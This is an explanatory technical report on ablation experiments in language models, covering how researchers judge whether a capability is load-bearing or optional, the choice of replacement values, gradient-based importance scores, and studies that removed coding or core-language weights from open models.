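# Load-Bearing and Optional Capabilities in AI Models

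## What makes a capability load-bearing or optional

A large language model is a program that predicts text. By training on a large amount of text, it learns many abilities, such as writing grammatical English, adding numbers, completing computer code, and naming the rivers of France. A capability is load-bearing if losing it makes other capabilities fail, including some that may seem to have little to do with it. A capability is optional if the others stay near their former level without it.

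Much of the interest in distinguishing load-bearing capabilities from optional ones is practical. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that a coding assistant carries a large amount of knowledge that nobody will use for coding. A smaller model without that knowledge would be cheaper to run. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with safety. A model with knowledge relevant to new cyberweapons is dangerous once the wrong people can access it, and filtering all such material out of the training data is impractical at full scale. Removing a capability after training makes sense only if the rest of the model still works. Other researchers mainly want to understand how models work. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether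 language and reasoning separate inside a model as they do in the human brain.

The main method is ablation, which means disabling a part and watching what fails. It comes from lesion studies of the brain. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that the French physician Pierre Flourens removed the cerebellum from animals and found that they lost coordination and balance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the method to two image-recognition networks and also tested whether the damaged networks recovered with further training.

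### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation; a model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion of them. A neuron is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a simple function of the sum.

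The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the output of the layer before. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two main parts. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the computation at a verb can draw on a subject ten words earlier. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons then process each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*). A component is any piece that an experimenter can alter separately, from a single weight to a whole layer.

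Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, on a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

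Researchers can disable components only in models whose weights they have, so most of the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters and from tiny networks trained on made-up tasks. Researchers mostly don't know whether the findings apply to the largest commercial models.

### Capabilities, tests and components

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a system's capabilities as the tasks it can carry out and how well it does them. Experimenters can't observe capabilities directly, only scores on tests. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating the score as the capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. They say nearly all current evaluations use the simplest theory available, which is that the capability is the average score over the questions.

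*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits a stricter theory to philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, who took up the problem in 2024. It holds that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that view, a model can have a capability and still fail a test of it, perhaps because of how the questions were worded. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that success depends heavily on the examples chosen and on how the user phrases the task, which makes it especially hard to establish that a model lacks a capability.

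This report defines a capability as something a model can do, measured by its score on a stated set of tests, because this simple definition is still the workable one for ablation work. Its drawback is that "the model lost arithmetic" always means that the model lost points on particular arithmetic questions, worded in a particular way.

A capability is distinct from the components that carry it, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. Bair and colleagues disabled single attention heads and small groups of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling two heads in the middle of the network lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, by about 35 points. Disabling a single head in the second layer did broader damage, lowering scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on a set of general tests. On the word problems, the model then often just repeated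 one sentence of its working.

That early head is clearly important, but the damage from removing it is not evidence that mathematics or programming is load-bearing. The experiment removed a component that many tasks use, rather than removing one capability and leaving the others intact. Tasks that share a component can fail together even if none of them depends on another.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*. They searched three models for weights that rank high in importance for computer code but not for general text, and set those weights to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing at most half a percent of the weights this way lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 62.8 to zero. The score on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, fell from 78.6 to 68.4, and the mathematics score fell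 from 81.5 to 18.0.

Kum and colleagues also ran a matched control, zeroing equally many weights of similar magnitude elsewhere in the model. The mathematics score fell only to 74.5, so the amount of damage does not explain the collapse. Mathematics may depend on coding, or the two capabilities may be entangled, meaning that they share weights and removing either one damages the other, although neither relies on the other. The scores would look the same in both cases. Kum and colleagues conclude only that the weights they found are biased towards code and not exclusive to it, which seems right.

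### Retention and its three settings

To compare losses across tests with different starting scores, researchers use retention, the score after an intervention divided by the score before it. Write $s_j$ for the model's original score on capability $j$, and $s_j^{-i}$ for its score on $j$ after an experimenter has removed capability $i$. Then

$$R_{i \to j} = \frac{s_j^{-i}}{s_j}$$

In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, removing coding leaves mathematics with a retention of 0.22 (18.0 / 81.5) and commonsense reasoning with 0.87. On multiple-choice tests, retention can overstate how much of a capability remains, because a model that guesses among four options still gets about a quarter of the questions right. A fall in score from 80 to 25 therefore gives a retention of 0.31 even though none of the capability is left.

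Let $F$ be the set of other capabilities that must survive, and $t$ the lowest acceptable retention. Capability $i$ is load-bearing, relative to $F$ and $t$, if $R_{i \to j}$ falls below $t$ for at least one $j$ in $F$. It is optional if $R_{i \to j}$ stays at or above $t$ for every $j$ in $F$. This classification is valid only if the model fails the tests for $i$ itself after the removal and a matched control does not produce the same losses. Even then, it describes only changes in scores, because low retention can come from shared weights as well as from real dependence, as the coding experiment shows.

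Whether a capability counts as load-bearing depends on what $F$ includes. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports experiments that switched off whole groups of components in two models. GSM8K scores dropped to zero under nearly all the ablations, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of telling facts from common falsehoods, dropped by less than 6% in most conditions. Someone who looked only at TruthfulQA would have judged most of the same components dispensable.

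The threshold $t$ also affects the classification, often in the middle of the range where real results fall. When Kum and colleagues removed coding from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, its mathematics score fell from 68.5 to 55.5, a retention of 0.81. Coding is therefore optional for mathematics in that model if $t$ is 0.8, but load-bearing if $t$ is 0.9. The threshold has to be based on what somebody wants the model for, because the data don't determine it.

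Finally, the experimenter must decide whether to allow retraining before measuring. Michaud and colleagues pruned (permanently deleted) neurons from a small network, and performance on the task they meant to keep deteriorated quickly. After 1,000 further training steps on that task, the network could do it again, even with more neurons gone. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived the pruning. Whether a capability is judged load-bearing or optional can easily differ before and after retraining. The experimenter must also state the amount of retraining, because with enough data and time a model can relearn almost anything, and every capability starts to look optional.

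### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together four questions that have different answers and call for different experiments.

Ablation shows fairly directly whether a model needs a component, as with the two mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. But a component can be needed without being enough for the task. When Bair and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the heads specific to a task and knocking out most of the others, the model did the task quite poorly. The mathematics heads are necessary for the mathematics score, but they are not where the model does the mathematics.

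To find out whether other capabilities need a given capability to run, an experimenter has to remove it and test the rest. Han and colleagues came close to this in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, which is unusually large for the field. They used 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they disabled the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most to it, then tested the model on the other 45. Disabling the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% on average, and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%.

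So those neurons are optional for reasoning. This doesn't establish that language itself is optional, because a 20.4% loss leaves most of the language ability intact, and a model that could not parse a question would have little to reason about. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes an attempt to remove 24 capabilities, one at a time, from a 1-billion-parameter model. Broad abilities such as dialogue and general text generation were hard to remove cleanly, which the paper attributes to the wide, shared circuitry behind them.

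Ablating a finished model cannot show whether a capability was needed to learn others, because that depends on the model's training history. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to report whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions together. When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, compared with none of 40 when it did not. The task is contrived, as Michaud and colleagues stress, and narrow training works well in many real domains.

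This kind of dependence can also run in only one direction. Lee and colleagues trained a model on addition and subtraction, with no multiplication or division in its data, and it still learned to add and subtract. Their result does not show whether a model could learn to multiply without first learning to add.

A model can fail every test of a capability and still recover it within a few training steps. Lee and colleagues taught a small model both English and Korean and then applied unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability. The model's Korean almost disappeared, but a little fine-tuning on Korean text brought it back. A baseline model of the same design, which had learned English but had never seen the Korean data, took much longer to learn Korean. The difference in speed is evidence that the unlearned model had kept something from its Korean training.

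### A worked example

This example model and all its numbers are invented. It scores 90 on grammar, 80 on arithmetic (tested with word problems), and 60 on French trivia. A team removes each of these three capabilities in turn from a fresh copy of the model and also runs a matched control. The table gives the retentions.

| Removed from the model | Grammar | Arithmetic | French trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
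| Grammar | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| French trivia | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Matched control | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The low figures on the diagonal (0.05, 0.04, 0.03) show that each removal worked. The control row rules out the amount of damage as an explanation. If the team wants all the remaining capabilities to keep at least 0.90 of their scores, grammar is load-bearing, since without it arithmetic drops to 0.30 and trivia to 0.25. Arithmetic and French trivia are optional.

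It is less obvious why arithmetic depends on grammar. The arithmetic test consists of word problems, and a model without grammar may be unable to read them. A single question can require several skills; Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which takes addition and subtraction. If the team tested bare sums such as 17 + 25 instead and found a retention of 0.95, the model could still calculate, and grammar would be load-bearing only for word problems.

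Next the team briefly fine-tunes the copy without grammar on 200 solved word problems. Arithmetic rises from 0.30 to 0.93, while grammar stays at 0.06 and trivia at 0.27. With the same model and measurements, grammar is now optional for a team that needs only arithmetic and can obtain 200 examples, but it is as load-bearing as before for a team that also needs trivia.

The team should still check where the recovered arithmetic came from. It can take a baseline model that learned grammar and French trivia but never arithmetic, and train it on the same 200 problems. If the baseline's score rises only from 2 to 8, while the damaged copy reached 74, then 200 problems are too few to teach arithmetic from scratch, and the copy must have kept most of what it had learned.

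Fine-tuning on word problems might instead have restored grammar to 0.90 along with arithmetic, since word problems are made of sentences. The recovery of arithmetic would then be no evidence that arithmetic can work without grammar, because the model would have regained both.

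## How ablation works and what it can show

In an ablation experiment, the experimenter chooses which components to disable, replaces their values with something uninformative, reruns the same tests, and compares the scores with those from a matched control. Several random controls are better than one because equally valid controls can do different amounts of damage.

The choice of components to ablate limits what the result can show. Some experimenters set weights to zero, which alters the network for every input. Others leave the weights unchanged and overwrite activations, the values that neurons or heads output while the model processes a given text. Low-rank removal deletes directions that span many weights.

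### What to put in the component's place

An activation varies with the input, so an experimenter who wants to disable it must choose a value to replace it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can hurt the model's performance. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input, while spoofing inserts false information that later layers use.

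One test case is a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small language model GPT-2-small completes with "John". Suppose that one attention head signals which name has occurred twice. Replacing its output with the output from a sentence about Alice and Bob deletes the signal for Mary, but also sends the later layers a signal for Alice, who isn't in the original prompt. If the model then fails, the false signal may be the cause, and only the effect of deleting the original signal measures how much the model needs the head.

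The common methods differ mainly in how much spoofing they risk.

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It assumes that zero is neutral, which is reasonable for a neuron whose values cluster around zero and wrong for one that normally sits near 5.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average over a set of inputs. It assumes that the average is a typical value. A neuron that is usually either at −3 or at 3 has a mean of 0, which it hardly ever outputs.
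- **Resample ablation** uses the component's value from another, randomly chosen input. The value is certain to be a real one, but it belongs to the wrong text.
- **Counterfactual ablation** also borrows a value, from an input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with other names. Somebody has to construct these pairs by hand for every task, and the borrowed value still carries information about the rest of the sentence.

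Li and Janson propose a further method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage. Write $A(x)$ for the component's ordinary output on input $x$, $M(x)$ for the model's ordinary prediction, and $M_A(x,a)$ for its prediction when the experimenter forces the component to the value $a$. The damage is the average distance $\mathcal{L}$ between the two predictions:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta(a)$$

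Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value chosen independently of the current input $x$. The damage they cause is either $\Delta(a)$ at one value or an average of $\Delta(a)$ over several, so it can't be lower than the minimum, $\Delta(a^*)$. Inserting the constant $a^*$ deletes as much information about $x$ as the other methods do, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from those methods to spoofing.

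The extra damage is large. For the median component of GPT-2-small on the name task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this argument, about nine tenths of the damage measured by zero ablation was unrelated to the information the component carried. The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson used the ranking from counterfactual ablation as the standard and scored the other methods on how well they agreed with it, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Optimal ablation scored 0.91, mean and resample ablation 0.83 each, and zero ablation 0.59.

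Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The best constant also depends on the task, so the best one for completing names may be a bad one for arithmetic. This makes the method awkward for removing a part once and then running many tests.

Mean and optimal ablation also cannot detect anything that a component contributes equally on every input. If its output never changes, the mean equals that output, and the ablation changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes a channel of nearly this kind in a small model trained on Python code. Fixing the channel at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while zeroing it raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. Zeroing also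 removes the channel's constant contribution, which the model relies on, whereas it barely relies on the channel's value varying.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared ablation methods on four models: the text generators OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and ViT, which classifies images. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%, using the same neurons for each method. The methods were zero, mean and resample ablation, plus "peak" ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with its most common value. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with half of the attention neurons ablated. For resampling, it shows the least damaging variant tried on each model.

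| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

The first three methods give similar results, probably because most of these neurons centre on zero, so their peak and mean are both close to zero. On ViT the differences between them are within the noise. On RoBERTa the order reverses once 90% of the neurons are gone, with 11.2% correct under zero ablation and 6.4% under peak ablation. Resampling is far worse on all three text models. In Mistral 7B, retention is 0.83 under mean ablation and 0.45 under resampling, so at a threshold of 0.8 the same neurons would count as dispensable under mean ablation but needed under resampling.

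This seems to contradict Li and Janson, who found zero ablation more damaging than resampling. The likely explanation is that the resampled values came from different sources. Li and Janson drew them from other prompts of the same task. Pochinkov and colleagues drew them from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text for the language models, and from random pixels for ViT, which is a much harsher substitution. So "resample ablation" can refer to different methods, depending on which inputs produced the substitute values.

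### Estimating importance without removing anything

Ablating the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model one at a time would take 8 billion rounds of testing, so researchers often estimate the effect of each removal from the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss changes as the weight moves slightly from its current value. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all the weights.

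Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to weight $\theta_i$, and let $H_{ij}$ be the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i \delta_j$$

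To ablate weight $i$ alone, the experimenter changes it by $\delta_i = -\theta_i$, which takes it to zero, and leaves all the others as they are. The change in loss is then

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\theta_i g_i + \frac{1}{2} H_{ii}\,\theta_i^2$$

The first-order importance score keeps only the first term and ignores its sign, since a large change in either direction marks the weight as influential:

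$$I_i = |\theta_i g_i|$$

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, currently 1.5, and the loss $L(w) = (w-2)^2$. The gradient is $2(1.5 - 2) = -1$, so the score is $|1.5 \times (-1)| = 1.5$. Setting the weight to zero actually raises the loss from 0.25 to 4, an increase of 3.75. The score correctly indicates that the weight matters, but it is less than half the actual increase. The missing 2.25 is exactly the curvature term, $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1.5^2$.

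Once training brings the weight to 2, where the loss is lowest, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even though removing the weight would raise the loss by 4. This is the method's most serious failure, because training pushes the average gradient towards zero for the weights it has tuned well. The score is still useful in practice because researchers compute it on a chosen body of text, such as computer code, rather than on the whole training mixture. A weight can be at its best value for the mixture while its gradient on code alone is still large.

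The estimate is also inaccurate when many weights are removed at once. Adding up the individual scores leaves out the terms $H_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$, which describe how the effect of removing one weight depends on whether another is still there. Li and Janson object more generally that a gradient describes only small changes around the current value, however many inputs it is averaged over, while ablation often makes a large change. Gao and colleagues compared the gradient-based estimate with a slower procedure that learns by trial which parts a task needs. At every level of performance they tested, circuits built from the parts with the highest gradient-based scores were far larger than the learned ones.

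### Removing the coding weights from three models

The study of coding by Kum and colleagues, in which zeroing half a percent or less of the weights wiped out programming, starts from this first-order score with one refinement. They divide a corpus $\mathcal{D}$ into domains $d$, presumably one for each language, and compute

$$I_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta_i) = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \Big|\, \theta_i \sum_{x \in d} g_i(x) \Big|$$

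Taking the absolute value separately for each domain stops gradients with opposite signs from cancelling out. If the summed gradient of a weight is +3 on Java and −3 on C, pooling the two would give a score of zero, while the formula gives $6|\theta_i|$.

They computed the score twice for every weight in the transformer layers, once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six natural languages. They excluded Python from the code because the HumanEval problems are in Python. To find the coding region, they took the top fraction $k$ of all weights for code and removed any that were also in the top fraction $k$ for Wikipedia. Without this step, the region would also include weights that the model needs for any text, and removing even one weight can sometimes disable a whole model.

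The three instruction-tuned models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. At $k = 0.5\%$, the region in the largest model contained about 24 million weights. Each region's matched control was a set of weights outside the region, with the same number from each weight matrix and the same spread of magnitudes. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the region's result first in each cell and the control's second.

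| Setting of $k$ | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HellaSwag (commonsense) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| 0.1% | 28.7 / 62.2 | 40.5 / 77.0 | 71.8 / 78.0 | 15.48 / 8.49 |
| 0.25% | 3.7 / 58.5 | 47.5 / 79.5 | 71.0 / 77.6 | 13.78 / 8.79 |
| 0.5% | 0.0 / 59.8 | 18.0 / 74.5 | 68.4 / 77.8 | 15.25 / 9.43 |
| 1% | 0.0 / 47.0 | 13.5 / 62.5 | 65.6 / 75.8 | 15.95 / 10.61 |

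The coding result is unusually clear for an ablation result. At 0.5%, the control barely affected coding. The other two models' coding scores also fell to exactly zero, from 48.8 for the smaller Llama and 38.4 for Mistral.

The other columns are less consistent. Kum and colleagues write that HellaSwag stays within a few points of its earlier score. That is true of Mistral (82.4 to 80.8) and the smaller Llama (69.2 to 67.4), but the larger Llama lost 10.2 points, while its control lost 0.8. The larger Llama's perplexity nearly doubled, so it was also clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

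The mathematics score fell in every condition, which is why Kum and colleagues call the region only code-biased. The procedure makes this drop likely because it excludes weights that matter for Wikipedia but not those that matter for mathematics. Any weights that both code and word problems use, but encyclopaedia articles don't, would therefore stay in the region. The amount of this overlap seems to vary between models. In the larger Llama, removing the region lowered the GSM8K score by 63.5 points, compared with 7 for the control. In Mistral, the drops were 22 and 15 points, so most of the loss would have followed from removing any similar set of weights. A natural next experiment would be to subtract the weights important for mathematics as well, and see whether coding can still fall to zero.

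Each condition had only one run, and some scores are noisy. The larger Llama scored seven points higher in mathematics after the 0.25% removal than after the 0.1% removal. Differences of a few points in these tables shouldn't be treated as evidence, but the collapse in coding is far too large for noise to explain.

Their second experiment tested whether the region survives the changes that people make to a model before using it. They applied seven treatments to each of the three models. Three were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, here four bits per weight. Three were forms of pruning, which set 30% of the weights to zero. The seventh was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns only a small correction to frozen weights. For the LoRA comparison, the original region came from a version of the same model fully fine-tuned on the same data. In each of the 21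 resulting models, they zeroed the weights on the original list without searching for the region again.

Coding scores fell to zero or nearly zero across the 21 models, while the matched controls scored 61% to 115% of the earlier score. When Kum and colleagues repeated the search on the treated models, the new lists contained only 22% to 73% of the original weights. Random variation in the sample texts can't explain the low overlap, since repeating the search on an unchanged model recovered at least 92.7% of the weights on average.

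Three groups of weights were removed separately to see which mattered: those on both lists, those only on the old list and those only on the new one. Removing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 models, in some cases even though they were the smallest group. In the smaller Llama after one kind of quantization, removing 4.2 million shared weights lowered the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6. Removing 6.1 million weights found only on the old list lowered it to 18.9, and removing 5.8 million found only on the new list lowered it to 33.5. These separate removals had no matched controls.

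However, ablating the shared weights alone brought coding to exactly zero in only 4 of the 21 models, and ablating weights that had dropped off the list could still do considerable damage. In the exceptional case, the larger Llama after pruning by magnitude, ablating the shared group did the least damage of the three. Ablating the listed weights is therefore a reliable way to disable coding, but the list is a poor guide to where coding is located in the model, since ablating many other sets of weights would probably have the same effect.

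### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for an ability if the ability fails without it. A set of components is sufficient if the ability survives when the experimenter ablates everything else. The mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found were necessary but not sufficient. A component can also be sufficient but not necessary, like either of two keys to the same car. Neural networks can have similar redundancy, since other components can immediately compensate for a missing one. The coding study tested only necessity. It did not test the coding region with the rest of the model ablated, and 24 million of the model's 8 billion weights would have been very unlikely to write a program on their own.

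Testing sufficiency requires a much smaller ability or a network built for the purpose, and Gao and colleagues used both. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one function over many parts. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

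For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Every node, meaning a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, got a switch. A training procedure adjusted the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Switched-off nodes stayed at their mean activation over the training data instead of going to zero. A circuit counted as successful if it reached a fixed target loss with every node outside it held at its mean.

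The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. With only these parts still responding to the input, the model performed the task nearly perfectly.

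In the reverse test, they ablated only the circuit, and performance collapsed. The circuits are both necessary and sufficient for these tasks, which ablation rarely shows in ordinary models. In dense models (those without the sparsity constraint) with the same overall loss, the smallest circuits that could perform the tasks were about 16 times larger.

The sufficiency result has two qualifications. The mean values outside the circuit still supply constants that the circuit may rely on, so the circuit works alone only in the sense that nothing else responds to the input. Gao and colleagues also rescaled the pruned model's final outputs to correct its confidence, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. Scale is the larger limitation, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of equal ability, and choosing a quotation mark is much simpler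 than writing a program that passes its tests.

### The objection from unfamiliar states

The main objection to ablation is that any replacement value can put the network into a state that did not occur in training, where its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it normally works. The same objection applies to other experiments that overwrite activations.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that using only values that the neurons actually produce does not avoid the problem. Suppose two neurons always output pairs of values within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. If an experimenter takes the first neuron's value from one input and keeps the second's from the other, the pair becomes (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues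 prove that such a combination exists unless the natural region is a box aligned with the neurons, where the values can vary independently.

An unnatural state can be harmless, for instance when it differs from a natural one only in ways that later layers ignore. A harmful one activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small example, a three-unit network that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. The experimenter takes a class-B input, [0, 0, 1, 0], and adds the average difference between the classes, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. The third unit, which adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two, receives $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$ and becomes active, while the other two stay inactive. The network outputs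 "A", as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

A test of necessity can overstate a component's importance, because ablation may disrupt the network so much that it fails at a task it could have done without the component. In a test of sufficiency, a hidden pathway could in principle let a circuit succeed in a way that the intact model never does.

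Gao and colleagues reply that leaving the familiar range should harm performance far more often than help it. A circuit that still works with everything else frozen has therefore passed a harder test than necessary. This is a good defence of sufficiency results, but it weakens necessity results because it grants that unfamiliar states do damage by themselves. It also gives a reason to trust findings that a capability is optional more than findings that it is load-bearing. Other capabilities that survive a removal have also survived the disturbance, but any that fail may have failed because of it.

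For one circuit, Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on ablation. The circuit helps the model close nested lists, and it measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit a bracket. This happened in the unaltered model and in dense models of similar ability. Confirmed predictions about an intact network are a strong answer to the objection, though so far only for very simple mechanisms. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not pass stricter tests, which replace every supposedly irrelevant value with any value it takes in natural text.

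Another reply is to measure the effect of the disturbance separately. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Mean ablation amounts to adding a set of numbers to the network's running state. They added the same numbers in shuffled order, which makes a disturbance of the same size in the same place but unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled disturbance lowered it by practically the same amount. Averaged over the blocks, the difference between the two was between −0.04 and +0.02 points. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, so the method does detect lost content where there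 is some.

Removing MambaVision blocks individually did so little damage that there was hardly room for a difference, and removing all blocks of one type together hurt far more than the shuffled equivalent. Still, the result exposes a gap in the coding study, whose control matched the number and magnitude of the weights but not how much removing them disturbs the activations. High-scoring weights are by construction the ones whose removal should change the output most, so the control probably disturbed the network less. General disturbance cannot easily explain a total loss of coding alongside a mostly intact HellaSwag score, though it may account for the ten points lost on HellaSwag.

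It is harder to say how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They studied patching, in which an experimenter inserts activations to change an answer, rather than ablation. The obvious warning sign, an inserted activation far from any natural one, was no use, and on one of their two tasks it did worse than chance at identifying the successes that came through a planted pathway.

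Liu and Chen got better results by checking neurons downstream of the intervention. They forced each one back into the range it shows on natural text and measured how much of the answer disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they deliberately kept the search from using the model's genuine signal. The check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is unnatural, so the low figures are encouraging but not conclusive.

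Grant and colleagues point out that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a model normally does arithmetic with certain heads needs the ablated network to be a fair guide to the intact one. A developer who wants to release a model that can't write malware doesn't need this, because people will use the ablated network itself. If another capability fails after the removal, the developer has lost it whatever the cause. A short period of further training can show whether the loss came mostly from the unnatural state, because it lets the remaining components adjust to the gap, as they did in the pruned networks of Michaud and colleagues.

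## Parts whose removal disables the whole model

Removing some components makes a language model produce gibberish on every subject. Such a component might hold the model's ability to use language, or it might only keep the computation stable enough for the rest of the network to work. The model's scores after an ablation can look much the same in either case.

### The core language region

The claim that language models have a core language region comes from *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Fudan University (2024). They further trained LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, two open models from Meta, on 100,000 text samples in each of six languages: Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese. For every weight, they added up the first-order importance score over all six. They then zeroed the 3% of weights in each matrix with the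 highest totals (roughly 200 million weights in the smaller model). For comparison, they zeroed the 3% with the lowest totals and a random 3%. The table shows the smaller model's perplexity in five languages.

| Language | Intact | Top 3% removed | Bottom 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.8 | 127,208 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Russian | 12.1 | 170,777 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 | 40,127 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
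| Italian | 14.9 | 58,909 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Japanese | 10.9 | 322,031 | 10.9 | 12.5 |

Removing the top weights raised perplexity above 40,000 in both models, in all 11 languages of the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues had not used five of those languages, including Italian and Japanese, to choose the weights. Removing only the top 1% also disabled the smaller model in all 30 languages tested, so they estimate that the core region makes up about 1% of the model.

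LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving them all the same probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged models had even higher perplexities because they gave high probabilities to wrong tokens. Their later layers seem to be receiving false information rather than just missing information. Li and Janson call this spoofing.

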